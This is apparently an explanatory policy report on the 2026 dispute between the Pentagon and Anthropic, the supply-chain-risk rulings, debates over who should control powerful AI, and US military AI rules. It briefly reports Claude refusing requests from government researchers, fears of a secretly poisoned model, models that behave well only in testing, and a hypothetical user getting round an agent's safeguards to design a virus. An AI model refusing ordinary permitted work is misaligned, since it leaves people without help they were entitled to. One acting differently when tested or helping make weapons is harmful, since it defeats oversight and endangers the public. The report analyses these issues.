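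This requires cheap and fairly capable AI, but not AI that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's other point about surveillance, that Claude might collect more information on Americans than its user intended, is again about unreliability. Congress can take years to close gaps in the law, and a company that sees a gap has to decide what to sell in the meantime, even if closing it should be left to Congress because nobody elected Anthropic.

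Anthropic also had deeper motives. It told the Pentagon that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". In a long essay in January, Amodei had called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A regime of that kind that could never be removed would be one of the existential catastrophes in the premise. This helps explain why Anthropic was willing to lose a large customer, but the company didn't need the Pentagon to accept the premise to justify either limit.

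### Do the Pentagon's reasons need it?

The Pentagon's first argument was that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the country fights, because they answer to the public and a company's executives don't. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* similarly objects to a "private veto over lawful operations". The institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, accepts that a company may decline military business, but objects to a company that becomes part of military systems and then keeps control over how the military uses them. The same objection would apply to a manufacturer that sold trucks to the army on the condition that the army never drove them into certain countries. Hegseth's version of the argument works for any supplier of anything important, so it doesn't depend on the premise of catastrophic AI risk,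 though the analyst Ben Thompson does use that premise to support government authority when he compares AI with nuclear weapons.

Michael's second argument was that people could die if commanders built a plan around Claude and it refused a task in the middle of a battle. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but Michael took the offer as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". His alarm is understandable, since an officer with missiles seconds away can't wait for an executive to answer a call.

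Michael's distrust grew further after an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about the use of Claude in an overseas operation, which media reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The US District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop the use of Claude, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection. But Michael saw even the question as a warning that the company might interfere in a future operation.

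Both arguments support the Pentagon buying AI from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch if it found the terms unacceptable. The arguments give much less support to Trump's order that every agency stop using Claude, because that order also covers civilian staff, such as tax officials, who are outside the military chain of command.

The strategy behind the dispute relies on the part of the premise that says AI will be transformative. Hegseth expects AI to "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". Michael has dismissed the fear of catastrophe. Together these beliefs strongly favor adopting AI quickly and give little reason to let a cautious supplier slow that down.

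### Two laws on supply-chain risk

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws at once, and each had to be challenged in a different court. Congress passed the older law in 2010 to protect military computer systems from attacks through suppliers. The newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers federal agencies in general. Their definitions of a supply-chain risk are similar but not identical:

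| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, add an unwanted function maliciously, or "otherwise subvert" a system | the same, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | US District Court in California | US Court of Appeals in Washington, D.C. |
| Outcome | for Anthropic, 27 August | for the Pentagon, 25 September, 2–1 |

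Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin suspended the government's measures while she considered the California case. In April, the D.C. judges refused to suspend the other designation. In their order, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war.

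### The California ruling

Lin decided that Anthropic didn't fit the first law's definition, which covers covert attacks, because the company had stated its terms openly. Bargaining stubbornly as a supplier didn't make it an adversary. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He never told Congress which milder measures he had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, instead of the under secretary for intelligence.

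The technical case for the designation had largely failed. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic showed that it had no access to installed models, and the government stopped arguing otherwise. The government then argued that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests every new version and decides whether to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model.

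The remaining reason was distrust of Anthropic. Lin found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, violating the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand, violating the Fifth. She cited Hegseth's complaint about "sanctimonious rhetoric" and Michael's about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found the government's behaviour inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly started using it.

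Lin gave Anthropic only part of what it asked for. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. But she objected to the extra penalties, particularly Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The government admitted that no statute authorised that ban.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the second law much more broadly. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the decision depended on the word "manipulate". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so in Katsas's view it manipulates how Claude works. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that he accepted Anthropic had "noble intentions", but he thought the law applied regardless of a supplier's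 motives.

The majority also found the Pentagon's fear reasonable. Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the dispute over the overseas operation left officials unsure what Claude would do next time. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's concern that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

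The evidence for this was weak. The researchers had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. But Katsas's reasoning doesn't depend on Anthropic changing a model that is already installed. Anthropic could train the next model to refuse more, and the military might discover this too late. Testing would catch an obvious refusal, but might miss one that appeared only in rare conditions.

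AI safety researchers similarly worry that models may behave well in tests and badly later. The Pentagon raised this worry about only one supplier, though it admitted that every AI model is a black box. In January Hegseth was willing to accept "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed. By March the Pentagon considered the chance of a hidden refusal serious enough to justify removing a model it had praised.

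Katsas and Rao also accepted that no milder measure would do. They reasoned that reviewing every system that used Claude would have been slow and uncertain, so Hegseth could choose a "clean break". They excused the lack of advance notice because they considered the matter urgent. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), they cited the start of the Iran war within days of the dispute. The law firm is sceptical of the claim of urgency because the Pentagon went on using Claude after calling it an urgent risk.

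Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, so in a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions it should cover only hostile or deceptive acts. Otherwise, she argued, any contractor with a restriction the government dislikes must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Her reading seems to fit the law's purpose better. The National Law Review points out that, on the majority's reading, a software company could be a supply-chain risk simply because it can cut off customers who don't pay. The government must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security, but judges who defer to that finding may rarely block an exclusion. The ruling could also cover guardrails that nobody in this dispute objected to. A company that trains its model to refuse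 help with biological weapons is "manipulating" it in the same sense, and so is OpenAI if its safety layer makes a model refuse a request.

### Was it the contract or the criticism?

The two courts could reach opposite results on the designations because the laws are worded differently, as Katsas said. But their findings about why the government acted contradict each other. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech. Katsas and Rao found no causal connection between the speech and the designation, and said the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

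The sequence of events partly supports the D.C. judges. Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei publicly refused, and he tied it to the contract. Anthropic had also campaigned for AI safety for years without losing its government work. But the dispute was already in the news by 24 February, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew because of what Anthropic told the press. The government also argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. If so, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the risk.

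The Pentagon probably wanted to replace Claude because of the contract dispute, but the criticism better explains why the punishment went so far beyond replacement. If the government had only wanted a more compliant supplier, it would not have needed to forbid contractors to use Claude in work unrelated to the military.

### What remains of the limits

Anthropic asked the full D.C. appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the same court reversed decisions favouring the executive branch.

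For now, Lin's ruling blocks the first designation, while the second lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts. Contractors may still use Claude for unrelated work. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) found that by 19 October the Pentagon had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly. But Michael had expected to finish moving the Pentagon's classified work to other suppliers by the end of September.

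Winning a rehearing would clear Anthropic's name and let it compete for defence contracts again. It would not bring back the two limits, because the Pentagon could still refuse to buy from any company that insisted on them.

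## If AI is as powerful as nuclear weapons, who should set its limits?

Neither court had to decide whether a company should have a say in how an army uses a technology as powerful as AI might become. The technology analyst Ben Thompson took up that question in *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in Stratechery on 2 March 2026, days after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. He argued that if Anthropic is right about how powerful AI will be, the company can't expect the government to leave it in control.

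### Thompson's argument

Thompson reasons roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic's Dario Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons. In January he said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".
2. Nuclear weapons change what other countries dare to do to their owner. The United States can bomb Iran, but not North Korea.
3. Laws and rights hold only if somebody can enforce them, so the side with the most force has the final say. No government will let a private company dictate terms over a weapon of that kind.
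4. If AI is becoming that powerful, a company that insists on the last word about its models is building a rival to the US military.
5. The company must therefore accept the government's authority, or the government will destroy it or remove its chief executive.

The argument is conditional, and Thompson says current models obviously don't rival the US military yet. He also thought the supply-chain designation was too extreme and wanted Anthropic to survive. He told the technology talk show TBPN that the essay was "not a normative article" and that he wished he had said so in it. He meant to describe what governments will do, whether or not they should.

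The essay also takes a side. Thompson writes that he would rather have the US government hold this power than Amodei, and that letting an unelected executive decide leads towards despotism. Birchtree's *What are you going to do, stop me?*, a blogger's reply, objects that nobody can offer a company only submission or destruction and then claim to be merely observing. A prediction that the government will crush Anthropic is a reason for the company to be careful, but not a reason to think the government would be right.

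Thompson argues that the more dangerous Anthropic says AI is, the weaker its claim to decide alone how people use it. The premise of catastrophic AI risk usually supports company guardrails, but in this argument it counts against them. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) points out that AI companies had used the nuclear comparison to present themselves as responsible stewards, and hadn't expected a government to agree about the danger and then reject them as the stewards. Someone who considers Claude ordinary software can defend Anthropic's two limits more simply, as a seller's terms of business.

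### Does the comparison hold?

Amodei was talking about exports. A technology can be too dangerous to sell to a rival without resembling a nuclear bomb in other ways. One obvious difference, as the technology writer M.G. Siegler observes, is that even people who fear AI accept that it has good uses, while it is hard to think of any for a nuclear bomb.

Thompson himself named two differences between AI and nuclear weapons in the interview. Inspectors can track uranium far more easily than software. The US government built the first nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build AI and need private customers to pay for it. He compared these companies to the early chipmaker Intel, whose co-founder Bob Noyce would sell chips to the government but not design them for it, because the government would never buy enough. By Thompson's estimate, AI companies spend close to $1 trillion a year on equipment,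 while government contracts bring in single-digit billions. A government that kept AI to itself, as it kept the bomb, would have to replace the private money.

Thompson also drops the nuclear comparison when he discusses open models. He thinks that the best defence against AI will be more AI, and that spreading it widely is therefore safer than leaving it to a few stewards, which very few people would say about nuclear weapons.

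Nuclear power is a better comparison for AI than nuclear weapons, because AI has so many civilian uses. In 1946 Congress moved control of atomic energy from the army to a civilian commission, and in 1954 it let private companies build and run reactors under licence. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* describes the layers of oversight that followed, including the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up an institute to improve safety at one another's plants. They had good reason to, since one plant's failure hurt every operator and public support for nuclear power had fallen from 69% to 46% in two years.

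This history offers an alternative to Thompson's choice between submission and destruction. A company can own and profit from something dangerous while obeying rules that legislators wrote. But the comparison with reactors is too reassuring if AI turns out to be a decisive weapon, because a power station doesn't give its owner military power.

### What would a government that believed this do?

Robert Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who has long called for more government oversight of AI, agrees with much of Thompson's general argument but doubts that it explains what the Pentagon did. A government that had just realised private companies were building something like nuclear weapons would worry about all of them. It would ask Congress for new powers, try to keep the designs from leaking to China, and avoid alienating the researchers it needed. Instead, in March, the government was punishing one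 company over a contract while signing a deal with its rival.

The government has since moved closer to what Wiblin described. In June it restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI and asked developers for early access to new ones. But it did this without new legislation, and President Trump still calls the danger a hoax.

In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, describes a further problem with the government's treatment of Anthropic. He says the administration believed in early 2026 that AI progress had begun to level off. If so, AI would soon be a commodity, and customers frightened by that treatment could easily buy it from another country. Ball himself expects rapid progress, which might make American models too good to give up. In that case, he says, the government had made an enemy of the industry that was about to build the most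 powerful technology ever.

Thompson's prediction has not come true so far. Anthropic kept its two limits and lost its place in Pentagon contracts, but the government did not destroy the company or remove Amodei. By September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged that it was winning the AI race. Thompson could fairly reply that AI isn't yet powerful enough to test his prediction.

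### The democratic case against a company's veto

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, made the democratic case in a post that Thompson quotes. Suppose a contract bans autonomous weapons except for defence. Someone has to decide which weapons count as autonomous, and whether defence includes protecting a ship during an attack or stationing a fleet off the coast of a country that feels threatened by it. If the supplier has a say in these decisions, executives such as Amodei help decide how the country fights, and voters can't remove them for deciding badly, as they can a president.

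This objection holds even for someone who supports both of Anthropic's limits. A supplier that can forbid the use of its models for mass surveillance could later forbid their use in defending Taiwan, because it wants to sell to China or has new owners. If only two or three companies make the best models, the army can't easily switch suppliers, and one company's terms start to work like national policy.

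Many of Anthropic's defenders answer that Congress is incapable of passing the laws that would make the company's limits unnecessary. Thompson has some sympathy for this argument, but says they should be honest about what they are proposing. If the law doesn't set the limits, someone else has to, and here that would be a private executive.

### The case for refusing to sell

Ball thinks the Pentagon probably shouldn't accept limits like Anthropic's, and that companies probably shouldn't ask for them. He compares two clauses in a contract for a fighter jet. Excluding flights above a certain altitude from the warranty is a technical judgement, while forbidding the air force to fly that high is a policy. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons was partly a technical judgement, since it was based on Claude's unreliability, but Ball thinks the terms as a whole felt more like policy.

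Still, Ball does not think such limits are outrageous. Military contracts contain many restrictions, including bans on using a communications system in certain countries. The Biden and Trump administrations had both accepted Anthropic's terms, and no law allows technical limits but forbids policy ones. If the Pentagon had changed its mind, he says, it should have cancelled the contract and issued a purchasing rule barring contractors from accepting such terms for classified work.

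Ball thinks punishing the company is different because it attacks private property. He imagines the military asking Google for everyone's search history and threatening to designate the company if it refuses. He sees no difference in principle between that and what happened to Anthropic. Wiblin adds that undemocratic governments force people to work on projects they oppose. He cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their AI as to say the military should use it however it wants. The poll weakens the claim that the public wanted the limits gone, though it was taken during a heated dispute and can't settle a constitutional question.

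Luckey and Ball both give good reasons for their positions, Luckey for a government refusing to sign a contract with such limits and Ball for a company being free to walk away. These positions are compatible as long as the army has other suppliers. Even OpenAI, the Pentagon's preferred supplier, kept some power to walk away. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes it as saying that it "could terminate" its contract if the government broke the terms.

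The compromise fails if one company has a model that an army can't do without and nobody else can match. A refusal to sell could then leave the country much weaker than a rival, so the premise does strengthen the government's claim in this case. But the government could ask Congress for the power to compel a sale, with compensation and a right of appeal to the courts.

### Which part of the government?

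Thompson says the decisions belong to "Congress and the President", as if the two were acting together. The blogger at Birchtree replies that Congress had passed no law on military uses of AI, so the demand for "any lawful use" came from the executive branch alone. John Gruber (2026), who reads Thompson's essay as a case against rule by corporations, also says Congress is absent. He notes that only Congress can legally rename the Defense Department the Department of War.

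Where Congress hasn't acted, "any lawful use" leaves the choice to the president and his officials. For example, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Thompson shares Anthropic's worry that computers remove the effort that once limited surveillance, and he wants Congress to address the problem with a new law.

Courts can't fill the gap, because they can only apply existing laws, and the judges in Washington, D.C. showed how readily they may defer to the Pentagon in wartime. Elections are also a weak check, because a voter gets one vote every four years on everything a president has done and may never learn about a secret surveillance programme. Ball therefore warns against equating democratic control with government control.

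Even if Thompson is right that a state must control a weapon this powerful, that does not settle what the state may do with it. Governments own nuclear weapons, and they have signed treaties to limit how many they keep and how they test them. If AI could make a tyranny permanent, the most worrying owner is the state, because it already has an army and a police force. Wiblin suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might even welcome limits in a contract, as protection against a less scrupulous successor.

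### Does wanting oversight mean accepting this?

Wiblin also answers a charge of hypocrisy from the investor Marc Andreessen, who had written that everyone who used to want government control of AI was now against it. Wiblin replies with an analogy. Someone who supports a law letting a fire chief close streets for public safety can still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes to let people through.

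For example, Amodei's company was still fighting the Pentagon in court when he called on Congress to give the government power to block the training or release of dangerous models. He wants the government to be able to stop Anthropic from building something too dangerous, but not to punish it for declining to help with surveillance. These aims are consistent, but an administration willing to punish a company for such a refusal might also misuse the power to block models, so the protections in such a law would matter as much as the power itself.

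### If AI is a weapon, why can anyone use it?

In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economist Noah Smith accepts most of Thompson's case. He thinks a state can't function without a monopoly on the use of force. Americans may own guns, but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working cannons. If Anthropic built a superintelligence and kept it under control, Smith writes, Amodei would be "the Emperor of Earth". He concludes that AI companies must either submit to the state or try to overthrow it.

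Smith also argues, as the Pentagon did not, that if AI agents are weapons, the government should be at least as worried about the millions of people who can use them. He imagines an angry teenager who gets around an agent's safeguards, has it design a lethal virus with a long incubation period, and tells it to find a laboratory that will make and post him a sample. Some dangerous machines, such as cars, are worth allowing because the economy depends on them. But Smith suspects that governments have left AI agents unregulated mainly because nobody has yet used one for a massacre.

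This is a good test of whether a government means what it says. If an administration calls AI too powerful for a supplier to restrict, but lets the public buy access to similar models without a licence, it is treating AI as a weapon only when that suits it. But the choice Smith offers is too narrow. A government can keep its monopoly on using force without being the only maker of weapons. Private companies build most of America's missiles and fighter jets without giving up their property or planning to seize power. They work under laws on who may buy the weapons and how to guard them.

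### Four ways to share control

The proposals for AI differ in who makes the decisions and who could stop them:

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Company limits | A supplier's executives | Customers who can switch supplier, or legislators |
| Legislation | Congress, and the officials who apply the law | Courts and voters |
| Public-private partnership | Officials and executives, by negotiation | Whoever the agreement names, if anyone |
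| Nationalisation | The officials who run the laboratories | Congress, courts and voters, but no independent supplier |

Companies can set limits much faster than Congress can, but somebody also has to limit the companies. Amodei said so himself in January, when he listed AI companies among the dangers, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Karpf would not trust the industry to police itself, least of all whichever company is ahead. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that the leading laboratories tried to do so by signing a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but that two months later Amodei was arguing that only a law could bind everyone.

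David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford compliance costs that would bankrupt a startup. This is a serious objection to rules on building AI, but a weak one to a law on what the Pentagon may do with AI, since that would cost a startup almost nothing. Such a law could include both of Anthropic's limits and would apply no matter which supplier the Pentagon chose.

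Others want the state to be more than a customer or a regulator. The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* argues that a democratic state has legitimacy no company can match, and suggests new kinds of partnership. It quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who has long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project".

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that the United States will move towards state control in stages. The government would first demand information, such as test results and incident reports, and then require its approval for some releases. Later it would bring the laboratories into classified work and claim priority on their computers. It would seize a company only if all this failed or a crisis struck. China could seize its laboratories much more easily, but it also has reason to steer them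 instead, because a takeover might drive away the researchers who make them valuable.

Partnership can give officials a lot of influence without a vote in Congress, and it can also involve unelected companies. Amazon's cloud business reportedly raised the alarm before the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies could become a kind of regulator because AI developers depend on their data centres.

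A partnership might also involve shared ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June that the public take half of the large AI companies and put the proceeds into a public wealth fund. Euronews (2026) reports that Altman supported the principle but not the figure. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* reports that Trump said he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on economics. A government with a half share would earn more whenever the companies sold more, which is awkward for their regulator. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions ideas that would separate the money from the control. Citizens would receive non-voting shares, while the government would hold a "golden share" that let it veto decisions that threatened public safety.

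People who want full nationalisation disagree about why. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs can't be trusted with, using the first step of Thompson's argument to reach a left-wing conclusion. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) makes an economic argument that doesn't depend on AI being dangerous. Models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, so the companies may never make lasting profits. If they fail, the government could turn them into national laboratories under democratic control.

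Of the four, nationalisation would usually concentrate power the most. The same government would build the models, use them and write the rules, and no supplier would be left to refuse an order. An independent board and strong courts could reduce the danger, but the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that an administration might test them. If one company got so far ahead that neither a competitor nor a government could check it, as Smith fears, leaving it alone would concentrate power even more than nationalisation would.

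### How a sceptic would rank them

Someone who rejects the premise has no reason to expect an Emperor of Earth, so the argument that AI is too powerful for private control no longer applies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who prefer competition and several regulators, would presumably rank legislation first. Company limits might come second, because a customer who dislikes one supplier's terms can buy a similar model from another. Partnership would come third, since it favours a few large companies, and nationalisation last.

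Other sceptics would rank these options differently. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both "hard" government ownership and the "soft" kind, equity stakes, and would probably trust contracts more than new laws. The Pentagon's Emil Michael would put limits set by companies last, at least where the army is the customer. A sceptic who cares mostly about inequality might support Sanders's fund because of the money, as long as the shares brought no control over what the models do.

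People who accept the premise don't all favour state control either. Those who mainly fear that AI will escape human control, or that China will get it first, may accept a government project as the lesser danger, but those who mainly fear a permanent dictatorship have a strong reason to keep the models, the army and the power to write the rules in separate hands.

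## Have governments' military AI rules followed their view of the risk?

Governments' views of AI risk do not reliably predict the rules they make for their own armed forces. The United Kingdom hosted the first international summit on the dangers of frontier AI in 2023, but in 2026 it reportedly resisted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. President Trump calls the fear of an AI catastrophe a hoax, yet his vice president, JD Vance, said in May 2026 that humans must make decisions over life and death. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation cited Vance's statement when it asked Congress for stricter rules. Officials usually justify military AI rules by the law of war or by military advantage, and seldom mention catastrophe.

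### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023 under President Biden. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a former official whose office rewrote the directive explains that it doesn't require a person to approve every attack, though many people think it does. The directive doesn't ban any autonomous weapons or restrict research and prototypes. It mainly adds two reviews by senior leaders for some kinds of autonomous weapon, one before the Pentagon starts to acquire the weapon and one before troops use it. A commander could therefore exercise judgment by sending an approved drone into an area where he expects to find only enemy tanks, and then let the drone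 choose which ones to attack.

According to GovConWire, the Pentagon said the directive was meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which are attacks that nobody meant to make. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, added that the 2023 version would help the United States remain the global leader in both developing such systems and safety. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems. Neither the Pentagon nor Human Rights Watch relied on the premise of catastrophic AI risk.

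Human Rights Watch has since said that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 memo apparently dropped the requirement for human judgement. The memo doesn't mention the requirement, although it created a board that can waive rules of this kind. Officials also kept treating the directive as current policy. On 19 May the Pentagon's Emil Michael told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He gave military reasons, citing what adversaries might be able to do and what the United States had learned in Iran. In June, the Associated Press's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) still described the 2023 text as the current directive.

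On 5 June, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The deadline was 3 September, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) points out that "human judgment" is undefined and that officials can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress.

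### Two presidents, two memoranda

In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25. It encouraged agencies to use AI but also reflected some concern about catastrophe. It directed government testers to check whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, or act autonomously in dangerous ways. The accompanying guidance barred agencies from removing people from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

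Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and its guidance on 5 June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the memorandum burdened the military with "ideological mandates" and left it too dependent on single suppliers. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls AI one of the most transformative technologies in the history of US national security. Trump's main reason for adopting AI quickly is "overmatch", a military lead too large for rivals to challenge. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from putting governance first to putting speed first.

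Even so, Trump's memorandum requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and tells agencies to prioritize research into these qualities. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. These are close to the goals of researchers who fear loss of control. Trump wants these qualities because commanders need equipment that does what they ask, so a government can fund this work without believing that AI might escape human control. But such a government may fund less of the work that matters most to those researchers, such as finding out whether a model behaves well only during testing.

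The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or substantially alter a system the military relies on. Michael had accused Anthropic of being able to do that. The published text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, so the limit in Biden's guidance has lapsed, although the classified annex or another policy may contain a similar one. The civil liberties group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's promises about rights and privacy as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

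### What the military is preparing for

The US military is already planning for weapons that need less human involvement. In April it revised its unpublished doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine as foreseeing "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas today a person initiates them. The doctrine adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It says this raises serious moral and legal problems and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply any. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

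Hegseth announced on 30 September that he wanted a new four-star command for drones and other autonomous systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should start operating by October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary laws, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. The Pentagon has also asked to raise the yearly budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion, more than 240 times as much.

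Officials don't always follow existing rules. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The office surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about the six responsible AI principles the department adopted in 2021. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system in use. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the Pentagon division that teaches staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised positions and was unlikely to fill the rest, and a lack of staff time could also limit the effect of a stricter directive.

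### The defence bill

Congress could give the Pentagon's rules the force of law through the National Defense Authorization Act, its annual defence policy bill. According to Just Security, five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026, before the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its version of the act. The bills varied widely, and some also dealt with surveillance of Americans.

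The committee's text follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text would turn the directive's phrase about human judgement into law and spell out what the phrase requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and switch it to manual control. The weapon would have to record how it selected targets, so that if a drone attacked an ambulance, investigators could check what the drone's sensors had detected and whether the operator had a chance to stop the attack. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses.

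The same text urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies and would create a command much like the one Hegseth wants. It assigns testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The committee would flatly prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator, had proposed a similar ban in March. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that some decisions are too consequential for machines and must stay with people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". This argument would apply even if AI made better decisions than people. It depends on the destructive power of nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone disputes, and doesn't require a belief in superintelligence.

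Kirsten Gillibrand, another Democratic senator, wanted to go further and ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left the ban out. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, she warned that using powerful AI without guardrails could have "catastrophic consequences". She came closer than her colleagues to invoking the premise of catastrophic AI risk, though she may have meant a smaller disaster.

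The House version would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate version has no such rule. With that extension, the directive could cover decision-support systems such as Maven, which helped planners draw up the target list that included the school in Minab. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the House bill would also create a faster process for approving and installing new AI models.

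Neither version was law by early December. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over total spending and the war with Iran. If the bill fails, the Senate's AI rules may get another chance, since Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) predicts that Reed will chair the Senate committee from January.

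### Geneva

The main international talks about autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has 128 member countries and covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support.

In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons, but the resolution couldn't oblige the convention's members to start them. The members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for a review conference, which is held once every five years. The chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding agreement. The United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding one, according to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a newsletter that compared press reports of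 the talks.

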